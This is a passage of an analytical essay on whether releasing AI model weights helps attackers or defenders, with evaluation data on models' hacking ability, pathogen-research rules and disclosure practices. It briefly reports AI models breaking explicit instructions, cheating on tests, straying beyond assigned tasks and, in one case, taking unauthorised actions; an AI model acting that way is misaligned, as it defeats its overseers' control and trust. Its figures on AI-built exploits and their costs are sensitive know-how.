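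He returned to the subject in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), which is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argued, one person with superintelligent hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to secure their systems. He added that defenders would have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models.

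Zuckerberg's two essays mix two ideas about how wide access to models makes people safer. The lawyer example relies on equality between the two sides, while the example of governments policing small attackers relies on the defenders running the same models on more machines. Equality alone does little to deter an attacker, who can choose when and where to strike.

Expected harm is H = n × a × s × V, where n is the number of actors able to attack, a is the chance that a given actor attacks, s is the chance that an attack succeeds, and V is the harm a successful attack does. Releasing a model raises n. If n rises a hundredfold and V stays the same, harm falls only if a × s drops to less than a hundredth of what it was.

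### The danger of a few owners

Zuckerberg wrote in 2026 that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, since nobody else could check them. The formula can include this danger if the possible attackers include the owners of closed models. All the numbers in this table are invented, and V is measured relative to the damage from one large cyberattack.

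| Situation | n | a | s | V | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five owners hold the only strong models | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Everyone has them, and attacks do limited damage | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |
| Everyone has them, and attacks can be catastrophic | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 100 | 500 |

Wide access halves the expected harm in the second row, assuming that it stops the five owners from abusing their power. In the third row it multiplies the harm by fifty. Someone can reasonably favour release if they fear a seizure of power and mostly expect ordinary crime from everyone else, but not if they expect people to start pandemics with homemade pathogens.

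The fear of concentration is a good argument against letting one company or government monopolise AI, but a weaker argument for releasing weights. Several companies already sell access to strong closed models, so people can use the technology without being able to alter it, though a company can withdraw its service. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, defends open models as protection against hacking and says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

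Meta itself has hesitated over releasing model weights. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might release less. A year later, Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release a version of a larger one. It also gave its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

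In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg treated biological and chemical misuse differently from hacking. He observed that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. If harmful cases began to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy." A company can adjust its next release, but people would still have the previous one. The historical record also comes from a time when few people had the necessary skill, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI gave that skill to many more.

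### Three replies

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex blog, replied to OpenAI within days of its founding. He imagined a group of wealthy people in the 1920s who feared that one country would get the atomic bomb first. They worked out how to build one from Model T Ford parts, though a small mistake in assembly would destroy half the world. To prevent a monopoly, they sent the instructions to every household.

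Alexander worried more about careless people than malicious ones. If a cautious laboratory shares its research while still testing for safety, the least cautious laboratory can use the research immediately. He also doubted that monopoly was such a threat, because governments tend to act against companies that grow too powerful. He argued that if AI became strong too quickly for a government to react, Dr. Evil would be dangerous and should not be given the research. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved gradually and many similar systems existed at once. AI development has been closer to that scenario so far, since several companies' models have stayed within months of one another.

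In a related criticism, Platformer objected that Zuckerberg's 2026 essay treats safety as a question of who has power, not of whether anyone can control the systems. Many friendly AIs might deter a human criminal, but a malfunctioning AI would not necessarily consider its chances of success.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered whether many AIs would keep one another in check. He thought they might fail together, because open development encourages laboratories to build on the same code, which can give their AIs the same flaws. He also doubted that a balance among competing AIs would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law.

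Bostrom's argument about attackers supposes that some technology will one day make destruction cheap and protection very expensive. His example is an engineered microorganism that could devastate the natural environment. If many people could make it, somebody eventually would, whether by accident, for blackmail or out of a wish to destroy. When one success is catastrophic, the number to look at is the chance of at least one success:

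chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each actor's chance of attacking and succeeding in a given year. If p is one in a thousand, five actors give a risk of about 0.5 per cent a year, and a thousand actors give 63 per cent. Deterrence might persuade 900 of the thousand to give up, but the remaining hundred would still produce a risk of nearly 10 per cent a year.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) thought governments could deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They thought terrorists and small pariah states would instead have to be kept from getting dangerous capabilities.

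Hendrycks and colleagues argue that technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Zuckerberg could accept that rule, but he disagrees with them about which kind of technology AI is. They think it often favours attackers, because cures take longer to develop than germs and because power grids and water systems run old software that their owners may not be able to update for years. They make an exception for software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser.

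### Whether release creates parity

Zuckerberg's 2024 argument holds only if everyone has similar generations of models. Researchers test this by measuring how old a closed model was when an open-weight model first matched it. Three organisations publish such measurements: the research group Epoch AI and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

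| Measured by | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
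| Epoch AI | General ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

The British figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American ones from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI published the general figure in May 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave the hacking figure in October. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.

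Open-weight models' lag behind closed models seems to have shortened since 2025, but the latest estimate of the lag in hacking is longer than the one from the summer. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown again. UK AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

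The open-weight model GLM-5.3 soon nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at turning flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, which runs the code on web pages, into working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it reported only a small lead for its own model.

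Open-weight models do worse than leading closed models at long attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen scenarios in simulated networks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations. In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the best American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

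Release has therefore not produced parity between people who use open weights and people who use the best closed models. The lag currently helps defenders by giving them time to find flaws with a better model than attackers can run in private. If defenders repair 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, about 11 per cent are left after ten months and 41 per cent after four, so cutting the lag from ten months to four would leave attackers nearly four times as many flaws to exploit. Releasing the strongest models at once, as a strict reading of the parity argument would require, would remove this head start.

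The defenders' larger stock of computers also matters less than Zuckerberg suggests, because a single attack is cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the older closed models they resembled. Anthropic's testers used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known flaw into a working attack, which took $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. A government may own thousands of times as many chips as a criminal, but they protect a hospital only if somebody uses them to check its systems.

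### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The best evidence for Zuckerberg's side is that open-weight models are now good at finding flaws and sometimes very cheap. The Israeli company A Security tested seven models on websites it had built with planted flaws that no model could have seen in training, and published the results on 23 November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, finding 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. These prices leave out several parts of a full scan, but a small business or a volunteer project could still afford this kind of checking.

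GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent of the flaws in each run, and all of them over three runs. If runs are independent, a flaw with a 14 per cent chance of being missed in one run has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of being missed in all three. A defender who runs the model three times and repairs every flaw it finds will therefore leave very little for an attacker with the same model, but after a single run there will be flaws left that a more persistent attacker can find. In this respect Zuckerberg is right that the side with more computing power has the advantage, provided it acts first.

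Finding a flaw may be most of an attacker's job, though, while defenders still need software makers to write a repair and users to install it. That often takes months, as the PHP emergency showed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study of the period between a repair's publication and its delivery. The Firefox browser's developers work in public, so anyone can see a repair before the update containing it reaches users. Given such repairs, GLM-5.3 built attacks that needed only one click from the victim for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox updates often, like Chrome, so this weakens the exception Hendrycks and colleagues made for frequently updated software.

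Some faults of these models inconvenience defenders more than attackers. DeepSeek's model went outside its assigned task more often than the others. An attacker may not care, but a company testing its own website doesn't want the model to interfere with somebody else's. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit instruction not to reproduce code from memory. In a related test, remembered code had also contributed to about 80 per cent of the model's successful runs that Irregular examined, so results on well-known software may overstate how well it finds new flaws.

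Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against the OpenAI model, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Delangue's argument applies best to companies like his own, which have skilled staff on hand, but most ransomware victims are more like the hospital.

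Some developers have tried giving defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, let a group of technology companies and software maintainers, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, use it first to search their own products for security flaws. Zuckerberg has proposed that laboratories similarly give governments unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that officials can repair critical systems before the public gets access.

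These programmes aim to lower s, the chance that an attack succeeds, while n stays small. Their benefit depends on keeping the model out of attackers' hands for a while, so they are evidence for delayed access, not immediate release. They mainly help the organisations on the list. A medical device maker outside the list gets no head start, and when open-weight models catch up a few months later, its customers face the same attacks as everyone else. An open-weight model is available to that manufacturer, which is a real advantage of release.

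### Whether private use hides the attacker

Punishment deters attackers only if somebody identifies them, and the company behind a closed model can sometimes help do that. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic could examine the group's requests, close its accounts and warn the targets. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have seen its requests.

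The effect on deterrence depends on how much this evidence raises the attacker's estimate of the chance of punishment. Suppose an attack costs 10, has an even chance of success, is worth 100 if it succeeds, and carries a punishment of 300 if the attacker is caught. If the attacker puts the chance of punishment at 10 per cent, the expected gain is 50 − 10 − 30 = 10. At 20 per cent, there is an expected loss of 20. If the developer's records raise the estimate from 10 to 20 per cent, releasing a comparable model removes the deterrent.

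Investigators rely on much more than AI records. They trace servers, payments and stolen data, and compare malicious programs with earlier ones. Private use of a model deprives them of AI records and may make the comparisons less useful, because AI can rewrite a program so that it no longer resembles its author's previous work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, and that this could tempt governments to launch them. This is an expectation, and they do not measure how often investigators fail.

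Some users of open-weight models still leave records. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a malicious program that used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to write commands, and tentatively linked the program to a Russian military hacking group. The program sent its requests to a hosting service, which could have noticed them. But some closed services may offer less evidence in future. Zuckerberg wants Meta's assistants to have a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user asks.

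Attribution matters least for attackers who don't fear punishment. A government's hackers are usually safe from arrest at home, and Anthropic's report led to no punishment that would obviously discourage another attempt. For a criminal in a country that cooperates with foreign police, the records that a closed service keeps are probably a stronger deterrent.

### Whether rival states are deterred or supplied

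Hamza Chaudhry, an American policy specialist quoted by TIME in 2024, replied that some of Zuckerberg's "large actors" aren't benevolent. A hostile government has both computing power and trained hackers, so it can get more from a downloaded model than almost anyone else. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. This is better evidence that releasing models equips rivals than that it deters them.

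In his 2024 essay Zuckerberg answered that keeping models closed would not stop China, because its spies could steal the weights. This argument applies only to governments able to steal them, and theft takes time and may fail. In his 2026 essay he calls even a two-month lead over rivals "incredibly valuable" and supports American export controls on AI chips to slow foreign laboratories. That makes the earlier argument harder to defend, because an American company that releases its best weights gives away some of its lead.

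China's laboratories now produce the leading open-weight models, so China mostly supplies these models rather than receiving them. In mid-October 2026 Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, as the strongest open-weight model for hacking. The United States can't recall it, and an American ban on releasing weights would not affect it. An American release therefore adds less for an attacker, as long as the American model is no stronger than GLM-5.3.

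Other governments can learn about Chinese AI capabilities by testing the models that Chinese laboratories release. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, without asking Z.ai for anything. It measured the model's ability to build attacks from known flaws and found that the model never refused such work, although the model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. Governments have rarely been able to examine a rival's technology so closely. But a released model gives only a lower bound on what its makers can do, and Chinese laboratories may have stronger models they have not released.

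Knowing the strength of a rival's released model may help a government prepare, but no evidence shows that it has led any government to call off an attack. Threats, such as the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would more plausibly deter governments. Sabotage requires a target, such as a data centre where a rival is training a model, and no useful target remains once thousands of people have copied the weights.

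Some American politicians worry less about being attacked with Chinese models than about relying on them. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees noted that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk that could take years to undo. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models as an alternative. Chinese hackers could download those American models too.

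### Recorded misuse and marginal risk

People have misused both open and closed models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 AI-made images of child sexual abuse on a single forum, where offenders discussed making them with open image software on their own computers. The same year, criminals advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, which its seller said was based on the open-weight model GPT-J. Some of the most serious hacking cases have involved closed models. Besides the suspected Chinese espionage, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment.

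These cases can't show whether attackers prefer open or closed models. Developers of closed models can see misuse and sometimes publish what they find, but nobody monitors most of what people do with downloaded weights. The image-abuse case came to light because offenders shared the results. A criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to find a flaw has no reason to tell anyone, and the victim may never learn which model was involved.

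Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more careful comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the question for any release is its marginal risk, which they would assess in six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Establish how serious the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
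4. Show what open models add.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some. The marginal risk for one kind of misuse is a poor guide to the risk for another. They judged it to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

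The hacking result needs updating because it rested on what models could do in early 2024. At the fourth step, there is now evidence of real added risk. On 100 randomly chosen tasks from Anthropic's internal test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. At the fifth step, the Firefox study suggests that prompt repairs don't reliably remove the risk, since attackers can use a published repair before users receive it. Tests can't show how many criminals will attempt such attacks.

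The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in cybersecurity. Tests since then support both sides, because models that cheaply find a website's flaws for its owner also cheaply turn those flaws into attacks for someone else.

The answer also depends on what a release is compared with. GLM-5.3 could carry out some attacks that its open-weight predecessor could not. It added no new ability beyond those of the best closed models, but it offered similar help on some tasks to people whom a closed service might have refused, recorded or banned. The release added less if attackers can easily trick closed services, as some clearly have.

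Releasing a model's weights therefore adds the most risk when the model is stronger than any other open-weight model. A model weaker than GLM-5.3 gives hackers little they couldn't already download, but the first company to release a model as strong as the best closed ones would end the defenders' head start. Other companies may catch up within months, so withholding the weights might delay attackers only that long. A few months is enough to repair many software flaws, but that delay would probably help much less against an engineered virus, since Koblentz estimates that a new vaccine takes eight to ten years.

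## Ways to disclose a danger without handing over the means

A scientist can withhold a virus's genetic sequence, and a company can withhold a model's weights, while still telling the public a good deal about them. In the earlier comparison of expected harm, which used invented numbers, building a defence and announcing it without explaining the weapon gave the best result. But an announcement alone doesn't provide all the benefits of openness.

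| Benefit of openness | What other people need | Does it survive if the means are withheld? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a danger | The conclusion | Yes |
| Showing that work is harmless | Access for somebody they trust | Yes, if that person can look anywhere |
| Building a defence | Working details | Only if the details reach people who can build it |
| Checking that a result is true | Working details or a sample | Only for those who get them |
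| Giving everyone the same means | The means | No |

The difficulty is that people who build a defence or check a result often need the same details as an attacker.

### Redaction, delay and selective sharing

Redaction means publishing a paper without the details needed to repeat the work. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, list the usual objections. Other scientists can't reproduce the study, its conclusion may depend on the missing data, and data that seem useless now may matter later.

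The National Academies explain that American export controls exempt openly published research, but a scientist who agrees to limit who sees a result may lose the exemption. Publishing everything can therefore be legally simpler than sending the details to a few trusted colleagues abroad. This was one reason redaction failed in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu, when the government's advisory board learned that the journals had to publish all of the methods and results or none.

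The editors of *Nature* decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, the journal's editor, asked who would hold the data, who would decide which scientists could see them, and how a university could keep them confidential. *Nature* sought technical assessments of six worrying papers in 2015 and 2016 and did not reject any on grounds of risk.

Delayed publication avoids most of these problems, because everyone eventually gets the full paper. Poste and Gillum (2023) describe researchers who showed that someone could hack the air-pressure systems that keep germs inside laboratories. The researchers posted a detailed account online, including a remedy, but an attacker might have read it before laboratories applied the remedy. Poste and Gillum would have preferred that the researchers first tell the equipment makers, the relevant agencies and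 the biosafety profession, as computer security researchers do. Delay works only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger, and authors can now avoid it by skipping journals and posting papers themselves.

### A case that worked and one that went wrong

Companies that make custom DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that the screening missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers kept the weakness secret and worked for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and policymakers on updates to the screening software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after the updates were in wide use.

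They gave the data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, which sorts them into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must state their identity, employer and purpose to a committee of experts, and sign an agreement. Under the arrangement, the material can be released if the danger fades and passed to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the arrangement running.

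This is close to the best outcome possible. The researchers could identify the people able to fix the weakness, and the fix was software. By announcing the fix afterwards, they also told would-be attackers that the trick was less likely to work, which is how disclosure can deter by denial. But the account is Microsoft's own, it gives no count of the companies that updated, and nobody can say whether any attacker had planned to use the weakness. Screening also can't stop orders placed with a company that doesn't screen.

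Selective sharing can fail, as it did after the discoverers of a botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence in 2013. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had asked Stephen Arnon's team in California for the bacterium in 2011 to test existing antitoxins, but received the sample only in January 2014, according to NPR (2014). A German specialist who asked for the sequence said that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum. The specialist replied that even part of the sequence would help hospitals recognise poisoned patients.

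California's health department told reporters that federal agencies wanted the sequence of a novel botulinum toxin kept secret, but later admitted that this was untrue. George Korch, a federal official, confirmed in the journal that the government had not recommended withholding it (*Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014)). A scientist and a journal had therefore decided on their own to withhold it, and no one else was responsible for getting the details to defenders.

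A reviewer had warned the journal that the paper would be of little use to biodefence without the sequence, and suggested waiting a year or two and publishing everything. Scientists later had to work out the sequence again. Food and Drug Administration researchers released it in December 2014, after the CDC found in early tests that an existing antitoxin worked, according to the infectious disease news service CIDRAP.

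Casadevall and colleagues had praised the redaction as responsible, but asked how other scientists would get the data. When one of them, Paul Keim, reviewed the episode in 2015, he still thought the journal had been right to publish a warning without the sequence. But he argued that a neutral third party should have shared the sequence in confidence, possibly with a date for its full release. IBBIS now does much the same for the protein data.

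### American rules on dangerous pathogen research

The United States has tried to deal with the problem earlier, when deciding which experiments to fund. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which merged three older policies. It covered dual-use research of concern on certain germs and toxins, and work expected to create or enhance germs that could cause a pandemic. Scientists, their institutions and the agencies funding them were to assess the risks and agree on precautions. The policy also kept free and open communication of research as a goal.

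Institutions were due to start applying the policy on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful in specified ways. Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

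The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, is the policy in force in December 2026. It works as follows:

- Federal agencies may not fund work that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as helping a germ to spread or to resist vaccines, if serious harm to society could result.
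- Work that might produce one of them needs a review by a new independent board, which should take no more than 90 days.
- Agencies may not fund research in countries that the government lists as a concern.
- The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say that their work isn't covered.
- Violators can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years.

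The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance and the board is working, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the board and 17 November for the guidance, although its opening section allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. Jones Day (2026) reports that covering all privately funded research would take new legislation, which a working group is still exploring.

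Few of these rules concern publication. Journals are only advised to consider extra review, and the government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not intended to impede publishing. A scientist's plan for reducing risk may include warning a journal before submitting a paper. The main effect is to prevent some findings from being made, at least with American public money. This removes the danger of publishing them, but also any warning they might have given. For example, the policy would bar funding for rebuilding an extinct virus, as scientists did with the 1918 influenza virus.

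The rules also have gaps. They cover work with biological agents, so they probably wouldn't apply to a study of how to hack a laboratory's ventilation. They don't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country or organisation of concern, so the ban wouldn't have applied to Microsoft's discovery.

Some scientists who want stricter rules dislike this version, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, said its vague wording could make it too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. The tuberculosis pauses support her worry, because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

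### From GPT-2 to Anthropic's limits

AI developers have tried similar methods. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It immediately released a version with 124 million weights, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Meanwhile it shared unreleased versions with outside researchers, who tested how convincing people found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

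The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the risk, but it couldn't have lasted much longer. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The absence of misuse may mean only that GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals.

Later models reached the public through paid services, and developers began publishing safety reports, often called system cards, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing both safety and competition. Readers can't tell how much such omissions protect the public rather than the company.

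| Practice | What the developer discloses | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Smaller models first, then the full one | Everyone, with early access for researchers | The researchers and, later, anyone |
| Safety report | Test results and safeguards | Everyone | Mainly the developer |
| Outside testing | The model, often before release | Government institutes and chosen companies | The testers, within the access they get |
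| Access for vetted users | The use of a restricted model | Approved organisations | The users, for their own purposes |
| Voluntary limits | What the company will hold back | Everyone | Nobody is required to |

Outside testing improves on a developer's own safety report because someone else chooses at least some of the questions. UK AISI and CAISI have tested closed models before release since 2024. They can publish a model's score for hacking ability without publishing the attacks, and defenders can use the score to estimate how long they have to prepare. But developers of closed models usually decide whether and when testers get access, and how much.

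Access for vetted users, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, gives defenders the means as well as the warning.

Anthropic has since gone further. In early September it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the second of the leading laboratories to admit such a pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

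The release limit resembles Microsoft's embargo more than GPT-2's staged release, because it depends on a defence rather than a schedule. A criminal who hears of it learns that the newest model isn't on sale, and perhaps that the eventual version will be better guarded. But the limit is voluntary, so Anthropic can lift it at any time.

### Reports that laws and agreements require

Amodei has argued that AI regulation should start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because rules written too early could be mere "safety theater". Evidence from the reports these laws require would then support stricter laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expects very powerful AI within a year or two, which is less time than legislatures need to learn from reports and act on them. That is a strong objection to stopping at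 transparency, though a legislature could pass both kinds of rule at once.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger the public, but they must explain the redactions and keep a complete copy for five years. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

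| Arrangement | What it asks for | Who receives it | Who can check or punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC yearly reports | Laboratories, biodefence work, outbreaks | Other member governments | Suspicious governments, with no formal procedure |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | The public, and the state for incidents | California's attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, under the EU's AI Act |
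| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents | Other signatories | Nobody |
| US–China incident channel | Word of AI incidents | The other government | Nobody |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine its maker. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, and the call has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States announced the incident channel in September 2026, after talks with China.

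The Californian and European rules are stronger than the BWC's reporting system in one respect. Most members of the treaty failed to report for over thirty years and faced no penalty, while a company that ignores SB 53 can be taken to court. The channel for reporting incidents is closest to the original purpose of the BWC reports, because a government that hears early about a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

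### No ban, so no proof of compliance

Meselson's argument for openness depended on the BWC's ban, but no treaty bans a class of AI model, so even an honest report on a dangerous model can't show whether the company has kept or broken an international rule. Under SB 53 a company must follow a safety framework that it writes itself. Its report can therefore show at most that it kept its own promises, which gives it a reason to promise little.

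For AI reports to work as Meselson wanted, governments would first have to agree on a limit. They could cap the computing used to train a model, or bar developers from selling or publishing a model that shows dangerous abilities in an agreed test until specified safeguards are in place.

A ban on publishing such weights would be unusually easy to police, because anyone could download a published model and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But testing after publication would be too late to prevent the harm, so inspectors would have to test models beforehand, on the developer's own machines. They would also have to agree on the test and keep it secret enough that developers couldn't train their models to fail it.

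A limit on training would be much harder to check. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose equipment, and that a country or company that kept training while others paused could take the lead.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit is 10²⁷ operations and a declared data centre has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together the chips perform 10²⁰ a second, so they would reach the limit in about 116 days, while a secret run on a tenth of them would take more than three years. A single visit would therefore prove little, but inspectors who could account for most of the chips' working time, for example through tamper-resistant logs, could rule out a large secret run there. They would also need a record of where the world's advanced chips had gone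 to find undeclared data centres. And because training methods improve, a fixed limit would permit stronger models every year.

According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help develop tools to slow AI down if necessary. The request suggests that these tools are not ready.

### Objections to selective disclosure

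Whoever chooses the approved users has power over everyone who isn't on the list. Large software companies got early access to Mythos Preview, while a German laboratory couldn't get a toxin's sequence. Goldstein, of the Council on Foreign Relations, sees Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview as one sign that its models have become central to American national security. After Anthropic published five cases of biological misuse of its models in September 2026, one scientist who commented on them worried that AI companies could decide which research was dangerous and "just shut it down."

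The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, has little sympathy with this complaint, pointing out that in all five cases the users had tried to hide their identity and get around the safeguards. Koblentz, asked about the same cases, said that nobody could tell whether the work belonged to a state weapons programme without knowing more about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding. A vetting committee would ask for much of that information. A better reply to the complaint is to take the decision away from the company, as Keim proposed for the toxin, and to publish the criteria and allow appeals. A committee would still tend to favour well-known institutions, but open release favours them too, since they have the staff and computers to make the most of it.

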